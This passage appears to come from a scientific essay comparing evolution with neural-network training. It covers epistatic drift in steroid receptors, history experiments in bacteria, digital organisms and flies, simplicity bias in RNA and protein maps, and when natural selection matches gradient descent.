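If a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the sequence, a measurement of that effect may stop being valid as the sequence evolves. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, studied how quickly this happens in the part of steroid hormone receptors that binds to DNA. They made nine versions of it, seven ancestral and two modern, covering 700 million years of evolution. In each version they tested all 19 alternative amino acids at each of 76 sites, or 1,444 mutations per protein. They measured the effects in yeast cells that glowed more brightly when the protein was more active.

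Sixty per cent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different versions of the protein, and 22 per cent were helpful in some and harmful in others. Each amino acid that changed during the protein's history altered the effects of about 60 possible mutations elsewhere, mostly by small amounts. For 92 per cent of the mutations whose effects changed, a random walk best described the change, with the effect moving up or down in small steps and no preferred direction. Park and colleagues call this epistatic drift.

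On this account, predictions usually decay gradually, without a single event that makes them wrong. The researchers gave each mutation a memory half-life, *h*, the amount of sequence change that halves the correlation between its earlier and later effects. After a sequence has diverged by an amount *d*, the correlation that remains is

2^(−*d*/*h*).

If the half-life *h* is 10 per cent, for example, the correlation falls to one-half after 10 per cent divergence and to one-eighth after 30 per cent. The shortest half-life was about 3 per cent.

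For about a quarter of the mutations, the effects in the ancestor of all steroid receptors explained only 10 per cent of the variation in effects in a modern human receptor. For another 20 per cent of mutations, the ancestral effects explained 68 per cent of the variation. The effects of the remaining 54 per cent hardly changed, but most of the mutations that showed no epistasis destroyed the protein in every version. Only 5 per cent of all mutations were non-destructive and had constant effects.

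Park and colleagues could predict how fast a mutation's effect would change better than they could predict what its new effect would be. Measurements in five of the nine versions of the protein gave a good estimate of this rate, but measurements in only two gave a poor one. A mutation's position in the protein was little help.

Work published in 2026 suggests that epistasis does not always make evolution so hard to predict. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* measured interactions between mutations in the same antibiotic-resistance enzyme that Weinreich and colleagues studied, and partly recovered those laboratory measurements from the sequences of distant relatives. Interactions that changed quickly would have left no such trace, so at least some of them must have lasted. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral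 protein evolution*, Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) also argue against giving epistasis too much credit for entrenchment, the process by which an old mutation becomes harder to reverse. How fast predictability decays probably differs from one protein to another.

### Shallow and deep histories

Results from proteins suggest that history should matter more the longer lineages have evolved separately. Researchers can test this directly with digital organisms, which are computer programs that evolve by natural selection because they copy themselves with errors and compete with one another. Researchers can control every condition and reconstruct every lineage exactly.

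Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, evolved ten populations from one ancestor in the same environment. They then restarted evolution from an early, a middle and a late point in each population's past, so the founders had shallow, intermediate or deep histories. The restarted populations evolved in one of two new environments, one that rewarded some of the same traits as the old environment and one that rewarded different traits.

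When the old and new environments overlapped, a deeper history had a larger effect. For populations with the deepest history, it mattered as much to final fitness as adaptation to the new environment did. When the new environment favoured different traits, adaptation mattered far more than even a deep history. Genome length, which was under weak selection, depended mostly on history and chance in both environments, much as cell size had in the bacteria. *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) had also found that history mattered less when the old and new environments were dissimilar. Traits that a population has already evolved may give it a lasting advantage if they are still useful, but in an unfamiliar environment every population has to evolve many new ones.

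In some digital lineages, a single mutation is the part of history that matters. Ferguson (2024) replayed the evolution of learning in digital organisms and found that every lineage in the study had at least one mutation that changed learning from a rare outcome to an almost certain one. How long a lineage has evolved is therefore only a rough guide to how much its history affects what evolves next, because one change can matter more than many others combined.

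Living bacteria gave a less orderly result. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) began with four natural strains of *E. coli*, which represented deep history. To represent shallow history, they made three altered versions of each strain, each with a different mutation known from an earlier laboratory experiment. This gave 16 founders, including the unaltered strains. Three populations from each founder evolved for 2,000 generations on each of four foods, for a total of 192 populations.

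On two of the four foods, the starting natural strain contributed more to final fitness than adaptation during the experiment did. Much of this contribution came from large differences in fitness between the strains at the outset. Adaptation had the largest effect on how much fitness changed, but for three of the foods, the natural strain also had a significant effect on that change. Chance usually had little effect.

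Among versions of the same natural strain, the less fit ones gained more in 15 of 16 comparisons, as in the yeast. Among the four natural strains, initial fitness did not consistently predict the gain, and on some foods the fitter strains tended to gain more. The catching-up rule may therefore hold only among sufficiently close relatives. It was still unknown in 2023 whether a similar rule holds for proteins over long periods, and the review *Epistasis and evolution* noted that year that studies such as that of Park and colleagues had not examined the question.

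### Exceptions to the usual pattern

In most historical difference experiments, fitness converges more than other traits, genetic sequence converges least, and convergence is weaker when the ancestors are more distantly related. Blount and colleagues found the same pattern across 51 evolution experiments, 14 of which had some form of this design.

Bedhomme and colleagues took 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to different hosts and grew them all in tobacco for 15 rounds of infection. By the end, the lineages' earlier differences in infectivity and in the harm they did to plants had largely disappeared. But the viruses still carried 68 of the 94 mutations they had acquired while adapting to their earlier hosts. They had also acquired 113 new ones, very few of which arose in more than one lineage, so their sequences had moved further apart.

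Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, found the reverse. They evolved *E. coli* in four environments for 1,000 generations and then moved all 16 populations to a fifth environment for another 1,000. Final fitness depended on a population's first environment, even among groups that had been equally fit at the time of the move. The first environment did not affect which genes mutated after the move. However, the genetic comparison used only 31 new mutations, so it could have missed a modest effect of history.

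In another experiment, history affected both fitness and the genes involved in adaptation. Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress is Contingent on Genetic Background*, took bacteria that had adapted to 42.2 °C and let them evolve for 1,000 generations at 19 °C. Half of the ten founders had adapted to heat through a mutation in the gene *rpoB* and half through one in *rho*. The two groups started with similar average fitness in the cold. By the end, the *rho* populations were 6.4 per cent fitter than the original ancestor, and the *rpoB* populations only 1.0 per cent fitter. Populations with different histories had also adapted through mutations in different sets of genes.

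Function can fail to converge too. All 24 of Xie and colleagues' main runs succeeded, but those runs selected for functions that had existed in the protein family's history. The researchers also selected for one that had never existed, binding NOXA but not BID. Human MCL-1, which binds both, evolved it easily. Two proteins that had evolved from human BCL-2 in the laboratory also bound both, yet the viruses carrying them died out under the same selection. These proteins could still evolve in other ways, since they readily lost NOXA binding in a separate test. Two proteins with the same function can therefore differ in how readily they evolve a new one. Similarly, two neural networks that behave alike may respond differently to further training.

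One experiment shows how much a single early change can affect later evolution. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) deleted the gene *fimA* from some of their *E. coli*. The bacteria need this gene to make the hair-like appendages that let them form a film on the surface of a liquid. Six populations with the gene and six without it evolved in test tubes, where oxygen is more plentiful near the surface, and another six of each evolved in well-mixed flasks.

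The deletion was beneficial at first in both containers, probably because the appendages take energy to build. After 215 generations, the populations without the gene in tubes had an average fitness of only 1.04 relative to their ancestor, while the averages for the other three groups were between 1.29 and 1.40. The populations without the gene still had room to improve despite starting out fitter, since those with the gene eventually overtook the ancestor without it. *E. coli* has other, normally silent genes for similar appendages, but none of the populations without *fimA* evolved the ability to form a film. In flasks, where a film is of little use, the deletion did not hold the bacteria back.

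New selection can undo the effects of a much longer history of selection in fruit flies. In *Beyond Fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied populations that breeders had selected for hundreds of generations to reproduce either early, on a 10-day cycle, or late, on a 28-day cycle. They switched ten populations of each type to the opposite schedule. After roughly 50 to 180 generations, depending on the trait and the direction of the switch, the switched flies matched the long-established populations on their new schedule in how fast they developed and in their death rates at each age.

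Their genomes also converged, contrary to the usual pattern. The researchers found no significant difference in variant frequencies between the switched and long-established populations at any of nearly 1.4 million variable sites. This is probably because the flies had kept the variation they needed. All the populations descended from the same base population, and flies reproduce sexually, so selection could reuse old variants in new combinations. In one early-reproducing population, closer sequencing found rare variants at about 24,000 sites that seemed to have lost their variation. The bacterial clones in the LTEE started without this kind of stored variation.

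## How biased variation makes outcomes repeat

Natural selection can act only on variants that already exist, and mutation produces some traits far more often than others. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis argues that this imbalance is a large part of why evolution repeats itself.

### A space too large to search

In a 2025 lecture, *Evolution, Algorithms, and Convergence*, Louis explained why convergence is puzzling: evolution can have tried only a minute fraction of the possible genetic sequences, so it seems impossible that two lineages would ever evolve the same thing. A collection with one copy of every possible DNA sequence 125 letters long would weigh more than the observable universe, and the human genome has three billion letters.

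Evolutionary outcomes repeat even in the laboratory. In the slides for another talk, *How evolution designs living matter*, Louis gives the example of the hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA molecule that cuts RNA. RNA has four letters, so there are 4^55, or about 10^33, sequences of 55 letters. Yet when researchers start from random RNA and select for molecules that can cut themselves, they repeatedly find the hammerhead.

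Conway Morris would explain this by selection, arguing that few designs work. Louis looks instead at the variation available to selection. Many twentieth-century biologists thought that mutation did not steer the outcome. Louis quotes Ernst Mayr, who wrote in 1963 that mutation merely supplies variation and that selection causes the change.

Louis's answer depends on the genotype–phenotype map. Many sequences produce the same trait, so a population only has to find one of them. The map is also very uneven, with some traits produced by far more sequences than others. RNA is the best-studied case, because a computer can quickly predict which letters of a strand will pair up when it folds. The sequence is the genotype and the folded shape is the phenotype. According to Louis, the roughly one billion sequences of 15 letters fold into only 431 shapes, and 26 of those shapes account for half of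 the sequences. If every shape had an equal share, 26 of them would account for 6 per cent.

### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out what this unevenness does to an evolving population. Suppose that *N* individuals all have the same trait, that each has a genome of *L* letters, and that each letter mutates with probability *μ* per generation. The population then produces about *NLμ* mutations per generation. Let *φ* be the probability that one of these mutations produces a certain new trait. The median time until the trait first appears is

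*T* = ln 2 / (*NLμφ*).

The formula needs a correction when the population is large but nearly uniform, because individuals with the same genome have the same possible mutations, and extra copies add few new variants. But in every case Schaper and Louis studied, the waiting time was inversely proportional to *φ*, so a trait that mutation produces a million times more often arrives about a million times sooner.

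This bias can matter more than fitness. Suppose that a population produces one mutation per generation, and that the probability *φ* of a mutation producing a given trait is 10⁻² for a common trait and 10⁻⁸ for a rare one. The median waits for the traits to first appear are about 69 generations and 69 million generations. Suppose also that the common trait raises fitness by 1 per cent and the rare one by 10 per cent. Most new mutants die out by chance, and one with a small advantage *s* becomes established with a probability of about 2*s*. The common trait therefore becomes established about once every 1/(0.01 × 0.02) = 5,000 generations, and the rare trait about once every 1/(10⁻⁸ × 0.2) = 500 million. The rare trait would become established first in only about one run in 100,000, despite its larger advantage.

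Nearly all the runs would produce the inferior trait. Repetition alone therefore doesn't show that a trait is the best available, or even that selection favored it over the alternatives.

Schaper and Louis tested the theory in simulations of RNA sequences 20 letters long, which fold into 11,219 shapes. Starting from one of the most common shapes, a population of 100 found the easiest new ones in about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, it had still not found more than 42 per cent of the shapes one mutation away from some sequence with the starting shape. They estimated that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations.

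They then tested which of two shapes would take over a population. Both were fitter than the shape the population started with, but mutation produced the first about 45 times as often as the second. The first was much more likely to take over, even when the second was much fitter. At high mutation rates the second shape had a further disadvantage. Fewer sequences fold into it, so its carriers' offspring lose it more often.

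The starting point still mattered. In the 20-letter simulations, 2,580 shapes could not be reached from the starting shape by a single mutation, even though some of them were common in the map as a whole.

### Why simple forms are common

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) propose that simple traits are much more common than complex ones, and explain why with a version of the monkey at a typewriter. A monkey that hits keys at random is very unlikely to type 01 repeated 500 times, because it has to get all 1,000 characters right. But if the keyboard belongs to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey only has to type a correct program of about 21 characters. Outputs with short programs are therefore far more likely to appear by chance than outputs that need long ones.

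Genomes resemble programs in that cells follow them to build something. Suppose a genome has 50 positions, each either 0 or 1, and that one shape requires specific values at 10 of them and another at 30. The remaining positions can take any value, so 2⁴⁰ genomes produce the first shape and 2²⁰ produce the second. Random mutation would produce the first, simpler shape about a million times more often. Symmetrical shapes tend to arise more often because one instruction can serve for several identical parts, so fewer positions need specific values.

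The general form of this argument is an upper limit on how often a random input to a map, such as a random genotype, produces the output *x*:

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*).

*K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*. The limit applies under certain conditions, including that the map has far more inputs than outputs and that its rules are simple. It prevents complex outputs from being common but allows simple outputs to be rare. However, outputs from random sampling are likely to lie close to the limit.

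No program can calculate *K* in general, so researchers use a measure they can compute instead. For RNA, Johnston and colleagues wrote each folded shape as a string of zeros and ones and measured how far it could be compressed. For complexes of several proteins, they used the minimum number of different binding surfaces needed to assemble the structure. With their illustrative values for proteins, *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0, requiring ten more kinds of surface lowers the limit by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 180. Their choice of measure had little effect on the qualitative pattern.

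They compared the theory with 34,287 known protein complexes. Among those with six parts, the most common structures needed few kinds of binding surface, and symmetrical structures were far more common than in a list of all possible arrangements. Selection could also explain this, because symmetrical complexes might work better. They therefore simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together, and gave the same top fitness to all 13,079,255 shapes that can be made from 16 tiles. The 17 most symmetrical made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over a population.

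These figures imply that outcomes are highly repeatable. If 17 shapes account for 30 per cent of the outcomes, the chance that two independent runs end in the same shape is at least 0.3²/17, or about 1 in 190. If all the shapes were equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 13 million. Selection cannot explain the difference, since it favoured none of these shapes over the others.

Evidence from natural RNA is more direct. Strands of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million shapes, but a database of 40,554 natural sequences contained only 17,603 of them. Shapes that random sequences folded into more often also occurred more often in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For strands of 100 letters, Johnston and colleagues grouped shapes by their broad outline and found a correlation of 0.92. Databases reflect what biologists chose to sequence, but the patterns were similar across databases and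 strand lengths.

They also studied a trait other than shape, using a standard model of how yeast cells control their division. They varied the model's 156 parameters at random and recorded how the concentration of one key molecule rose and fell. Of the patterns they found, the one in real yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent.

### Random weights and simple functions

Louis's group applied the same reasoning to neural networks, treating the weights as the genotype and the function the network computes as the phenotype. Many weight settings give the same function, and random settings might favour simple functions for much the same reason that random genomes favour simple shapes.

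In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether this bias also determines what SGD finds. They compared SGD with random sampling, an imaginary procedure that draws weights at random until a network fits all the training data. In their main test, they trained a network a million times, from different initial weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run ended when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images, which have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. The same few tens of these sets accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling.

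The agreement is striking but narrow. Both procedures classified about 98 per cent of the new images correctly and made most of their mistakes on a few difficult ones, so the agreement largely reflects errors on the same images. The test images also resembled the training images, so the agreement may not extend to other kinds of input, where goal misgeneralisation would appear. Because drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, the researchers estimated the results of random sampling with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

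Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) later changed the bias itself in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using small networks that take seven binary digits as input and output yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. With ordinary initial weights, random networks were strongly biased towards simple functions. Drawing the weights from a wider range weakened this bias. After training on half the inputs, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the other half than the ordinary networks when the correct function was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

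Weakening the bias modestly does so much harm because complex functions outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. In the ordinary networks, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), so the two effects cancelled out. If the probability fell only as 2^(−*K*/2), each function that was 20 bits more complex would be about 1,000 times less likely, but there would be about a million times as many of them. Together, the more complex functions would be about 1,000 times more likely than the simpler ones, so a network that fitted the training data would usually have learned a needlessly complicated function.

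The experiment shows that the network's design and initial weights can strongly affect what it learns, even when SGD does the training, but it does not rule out a contribution from SGD. Mingard and colleagues were explaining why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces.

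### Does SGD add anything?

The volume hypothesis is the claim that random sampling can account for most of what SGD achieves. On this view, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space. Chiang and colleagues proposed it in 2022, after they drew random weights until a network fitted a small training set and found that these networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

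Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to SGD's initial weights, which were so large that the gradients became very small as soon as the network fitted the data, and training effectively stopped. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, SGD and random sampling both averaged about 83 per cent accuracy on new images. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while random sampling did no better. Widening the networks also helped SGD but not random sampling, so in these tests SGD had a useful bias of its own.

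Such experiments can use only tiny training sets, because a random guess matches 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4 billion. In *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space contains networks of each quality. Contrary to Peleg and Hein, they found that typical networks with a low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD and similar methods.

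Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the two sides disagree because each used a different amount of data. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings fitted all the training images and how well those settings did on new ones. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights and sorted images of digits or clothing into ten categories.

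| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, SGD | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

With 30 images, many weight settings fit the data and most generalise badly, but SGD reliably finds unusually good ones. More data narrow the range of settings that fit, and a typical one performs closer to what SGD finds. SGD's lead over a typical setting fell from 27 points to 7 for the digits, and from 25 points to 7 for clothing before rising slightly to 8. SGD was still ahead in every network tested with 600 images, so it is an extrapolation to say that the gap would close with much more data.

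The shape of the network also matters, but the effect of depth differs between studies. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified kind of network, random sampling generalises better as layers are added and worse as the layers get wider. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra layers made both random sampling and SGD generalise worse.

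Even equal accuracy would not make the two methods equivalent. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned a kind of arithmetic, some through a sampling method and others through AdamW, a widely used relative of SGD. The researchers then made the networks memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks still got about 95 per cent of the original problems right, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75 per cent. The difference appeared only after the networks were trained on the new data, much as proteins that share a function can differ in what they can evolve next.

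### Limits of the argument

Selection can override biased variation when both traits are available. In the example of the common and rare traits, the population produced one mutation per generation. If it produced a billion, about ten individuals with the rare trait would appear in every generation, and the fitter trait would probably take over. Biased variation therefore matters most when good variants are scarce. Johnston and colleagues accept that its effect may be weak for traits that depend on many genes and already vary within a population. They expect it to matter mainly for new traits and over long periods.

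The evidence from biology also comes mostly from small maps, such as short RNA strands and sticky tiles. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extended the work to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins used as a simple model of how bodies develop, and found a bias towards simple forms there as well. But biologists have far less data on real development than on RNA or proteins, so clear evidence of such a bias is harder to find. The neural networks in these studies are tiny by current standards, most of them classified images or short strings of digits, and none had anything like a goal.

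How widely the results would repeat also depends on where the map comes from. Chemistry determines how RNA folds, so any two lineages that use RNA share the same bias. Lineages inherit their system of development, however, so repetition that depends on it may be contingent, as Powell and Mariscal argue. In neural networks, developers choose the map when they choose the design, and in the 2025 experiment, changing the spread of the initial weights was enough to weaken the map's bias. Two companies that use similar designs may get similar results partly because their maps have similar biases.

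Evolution and training are both biased towards simplicity, but they need not favour the same solutions, because what counts as simple depends on the map. A protein complex is simple if it needs few kinds of binding surface, and a network's function is simple if its list of answers compresses well. The upper limit also does not determine which of several simple outputs will be common. For example, the agent that learned to run to the end of the level could have learned to collect the coin instead. Both goals are easy to describe, so a general preference for simplicity would not have let its developers predict which one it would learn.

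The arrival of the frequent also cannot explain why SGD often finds the functions that random sampling favours. A population has to wait for mutation to produce a trait before selection can favour it, whereas SGD computes from the gradient which changes to the weights will lower the loss before making any of them. Johnston and colleagues, however, take the similarity between SGD and random sampling as support for applying their account widely.

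## When natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically equivalent

Under certain conditions, natural selection follows a gradient on average, even though it does not calculate one. The clearest proof is from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), who showed in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that when a single neural network changes by small enough random mutations, its weights follow gradient descent with random noise added.

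### Mutating a single network

Each cycle of the procedure begins with a mutation, which adds a random number to every weight. These numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, so *σ* is the typical size of a mutation. The procedure then calculates Δ*U*, the resulting change in the loss. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*) and otherwise restores the old weights. The strictness of selection depends on *β*, ranging from *β* = 0, where every mutation survives, to infinite *β*, where no harmful mutation does.

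The case of one weight shows why this amounts to gradient descent. Suppose the loss rises with slope *g* as the weight increases, so a small mutation *ε* changes the loss by about *gε*. If *g* is positive, negative mutations lower the loss and always survive. Positive ones survive with probability e^(−*βgε*), which is close to 1 − *βgε* when *βgε* is small. If every mutation survived, the moves would average zero, because positive and negative mutations are equally likely. But selection removes a fraction *βgε* of the positive moves of size *ε*, which takes *βgε*² off the average for those moves. The average of *ε*² over all mutations is *σ*², and the positive ones supply half of it. The average move per mutation is therefore

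−(*βσ*²/2) × *g*.

Gradient descent moves the weight by −*η* × *g*, so it matches natural selection if the learning rate is *η* = *βσ*²/2. The same holds for every weight in a large network, because the weights mutate independently.

The noise is large, however. In the earlier example of a network with the loss (*w* − 3)², starting at *w* = 5, the slope is 4. If *σ* is 0.01 and *β* is 1, the average mutation moves the weight by only −0.0002, while the random part of the move has a standard deviation of about 0.01, fifty times as much. After 2,500 mutations, the weight would average about 4.56 over many runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. In the long run, it would keep fluctuating around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, which a larger *β* would reduce.

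At infinite *β*, the average move is about 0.4*σ* in the downhill direction, no matter how steep the slope is. This corresponds to gradient descent that uses only the gradient's direction, not its length.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 weights and infinite *β*, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. With 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs nearly matched the network that gradient descent produced. At a finite *β*, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, although their average still approximated it. With large enough mutations, the average no longer matched gradient descent either.

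*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that a single changing individual can build up complex adaptations, though it accepts that a population of one falls outside the standard definition of natural selection. Arthur's example is a lock with 23 letter wheels. Guessing random combinations at one per second would take about 10²⁵ years to find a given phrase, whereas keeping each correct letter would take about ten minutes.

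### The conditions for an equivalence

The argument also works for other rules of selection. Imagine an organism that splits into two offspring, one of which becomes the parent of the next generation, with the fitter more likely to win. Its lineage climbs the fitness gradient on average if six conditions hold:

1. Each genome has a fixed fitness, which varies smoothly from one genome to the next.
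2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers whose length never changes.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population never exceeds one parent or two offspring.
6. Organisms do not exchange genes.

The equivalence depends largely on the third condition, under which every mutation has an equally likely opposite. Whichever of the two increases fitness becomes fixed more often. Steps perpendicular to the gradient cancel out, so the average step follows the gradient. If mutation favours some directions, as it does in the uneven genotype–phenotype maps of RNA, the average step is biased towards them.

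The last two conditions can be replaced by others. A large population behaves like a single point if each mutation either takes over or dies out before the next one arises. If many mutations spread at once, gene exchange can restore the equivalence by mixing them so thoroughly that the spread of each depends only on its own effect on fitness. This requires the mutations to be too small to alter one another's effects. The bacteria in the LTEE meet neither alternative, because lineages with different mutations compete at the same time and don't exchange genes.

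Even under all six conditions, there is good reason not to call the process SGD. SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples, whereas this model's noise comes from mutation and chance in selection. Suppose half the training examples push two weights up and the other half push both down equally hard. Their overall gradient is zero, but each batch moves them up or down together. In the selection model, they would move independently.

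Selection and plain SGD can also differ in step size. SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on how steep the gradient is. Whitelam and colleagues' calculation shows that selection does the same when mutations are small and *β* is finite, but at infinite *β* its average step has the same length on gentle and steep slopes.

A deeper objection is that the result was almost inevitable. If a method only compares fitness at nearby points and treats all directions alike, only the gradient can give its average step a direction, so very different methods would pass the same test.

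The best defence of the claim is that it concerns a family of methods. Engineers already use variants of SGD that rescale their steps, and selection would fit among them. Selection's noise could also become more like SGD's if each generation faced a random sample of environments, much as each training step uses a random batch. This is a fair defence of the claim about average direction, but it helps less with repeatability, because noise is what makes runs from the same start differ.

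Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) added batches to the model in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. Their algorithm tries many random changes to the weights, scores them all on the same batch and keeps the best. They proved that its step approaches SGD's as the number of candidates approaches infinity and the step size approaches zero. The first condition is hard to approximate because, with 100 weights, fewer than one random direction in 10³⁰ lies within 30 degrees of the gradient.

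Yet with only 20 candidates per step, the algorithm trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits with over 60 per cent accuracy in 800 steps. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that many different directions lead to improvement. SGD steps computed from different batches of four images typically pointed about 80 degrees apart. The experiment therefore shows that random search can learn without staying close to the gradient, but it doesn't show that random search imitates SGD.

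### How variation steers a population

Biologists usually describe selection through the frequencies of types in a population. In the replicator equation, the frequency *p* of a type with fitness *f* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*f* − *F*),

where *F* is the population's mean fitness. If there are two types and one has an advantage *s*, this becomes *sp*(1 − *p*). An advantage of 0.1 raises the better type's frequency by 0.025 per unit of time when it makes up half of the population, but by only about 0.001 when it makes up 1 per cent.

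The ordinary gradient of mean fitness is *s*, whatever the value of *p*. The replicator equation multiplies this gradient by *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much the population varies. The product is the natural gradient, which measures the size of a change by how easily it could be detected in a sample, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50 to 51. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) derives the replicator equation from this measure of distance, and *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) proves a similar result for populations whose traits follow a normal distribution. However, *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the more general replicator equation does not always follow a gradient.

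For normally distributed traits, Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, write the change in the average traits as the population's variation multiplied by the fitness gradient. This has the same form as the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how traits will respond to selection:

Δ*z* = *Gb*.

Here Δ*z* is the change in the average traits and *b* lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait. *G* is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and of how the traits vary together.

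Suppose height and weight vary independently and fitness rises equally steeply with each, but height has 100 times as much heritable variation as weight. Height will then respond 100 times as much to selection. If tall animals also tend to inherit greater weight, selection for height alone will make the population heavier. A trait with no heritable variation won't respond at all, however useful a change would be.

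Plain gradient descent on the weights corresponds to a *G* with equal variation in every weight and no correlations between weights. Whitelam and colleagues built this into their main model by giving every weight the same mutation size, but they also considered unequal sizes. At a finite *β*, a weight whose mutations are twice as large learns four times as fast, because the learning rate is proportional to *σ*².

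A closer counterpart to *G* is the table *K*, which helps determine how a network's outputs change during training. A small training step changes the outputs by −*η* times *K* times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. *K* records how far different outputs depend on the same weights, so training a network on one image also changes its answers to others. In both equations, the same outside pressure can produce different responses, but *G* depends on which variants a population contains, while *K* depends on the network's design and current weights.

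Selection also uses up variation, so it resembles gradient descent less over longer periods. Otwinowski and LaMont show that as selection continues, the spread of traits adjusts to the curvature of the fitness landscape, and the average trait moves as in Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. With fitness −(*x* − 3)² and an average of 5, the slope is −4 and the curvature 2, so the average moves by −2, straight to the peak. This approximation fails once the population has too few suitable variants.

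### Climbing with a cloud of networks

Larger mutations can change where a search ends up. An evolution strategy is an algorithm that keeps one central setting of the weights, tests many randomly altered copies, and moves the centre towards the copies that scored well. It resembles finite differences, which estimates a gradient by making tiny changes and measuring their effects. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argued that finite differences optimises the score of one setting, while an evolution strategy optimises the average score of all the altered copies.

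Suppose one peak has a height of 10 and a width of 0.1, and another has a height of 6 and a width of 1, both shaped like a normal curve. If the copies have a standard deviation of 0.2, a cloud of them centred on the sharp peak scores about 4.5 on average, while one centred on the broad peak scores about 5.9. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the cloud on the sharp peak scores much higher than the one on the broad peak.

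Lehman and colleagues found such differences on simple artificial landscapes. A wide cloud could pass over a series of small peaks that trapped finite differences, but it got stuck on a narrowing ridge that finite differences climbed to the end. On a ring-shaped peak with a hole in the middle, the wide cloud ended up centred over the hole, where fitness was lowest.

They then trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. Networks trained with the evolution strategy kept much more of their performance after random changes to their weights than equally good networks trained with a gradient-based method or a genetic algorithm. These changes were the same size as those used in the evolution strategy's training, so the test measured the kind of robustness that this training rewards.

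Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, replied that evolution strategies and finite differences become nearly the same in large networks if they use changes of the same size. Both approximate the true gradient only if *σ* is small. In the walking experiment *σ* was 0.02, which across 167,000 weights gives each change a total length of about 8. Lehman and colleagues agree that an evolution strategy with a small *σ* behaves like finite differences, so the dispute is mostly about how large a change can be before the gradient no longer approximates its effects.

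A flat minimum is a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Many researchers have thought that networks in flat minima generalise better. Kucharavy and colleagues proposed another interpretation, based on evolutionary theory, in which organisms on a flat fitness peak tolerate mutations well. They trained networks on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. Networks in flatter minima were better at recognising corrupted images, but they did not handle the new digits better or learn them faster after allowing for their head start on the familiar ones. These networks had also trained with smaller batches and with parts randomly switched off, so flatness may not explain why they did better on corrupted images. Learning new digits also tests only part of generalisation.

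### What the match leaves open

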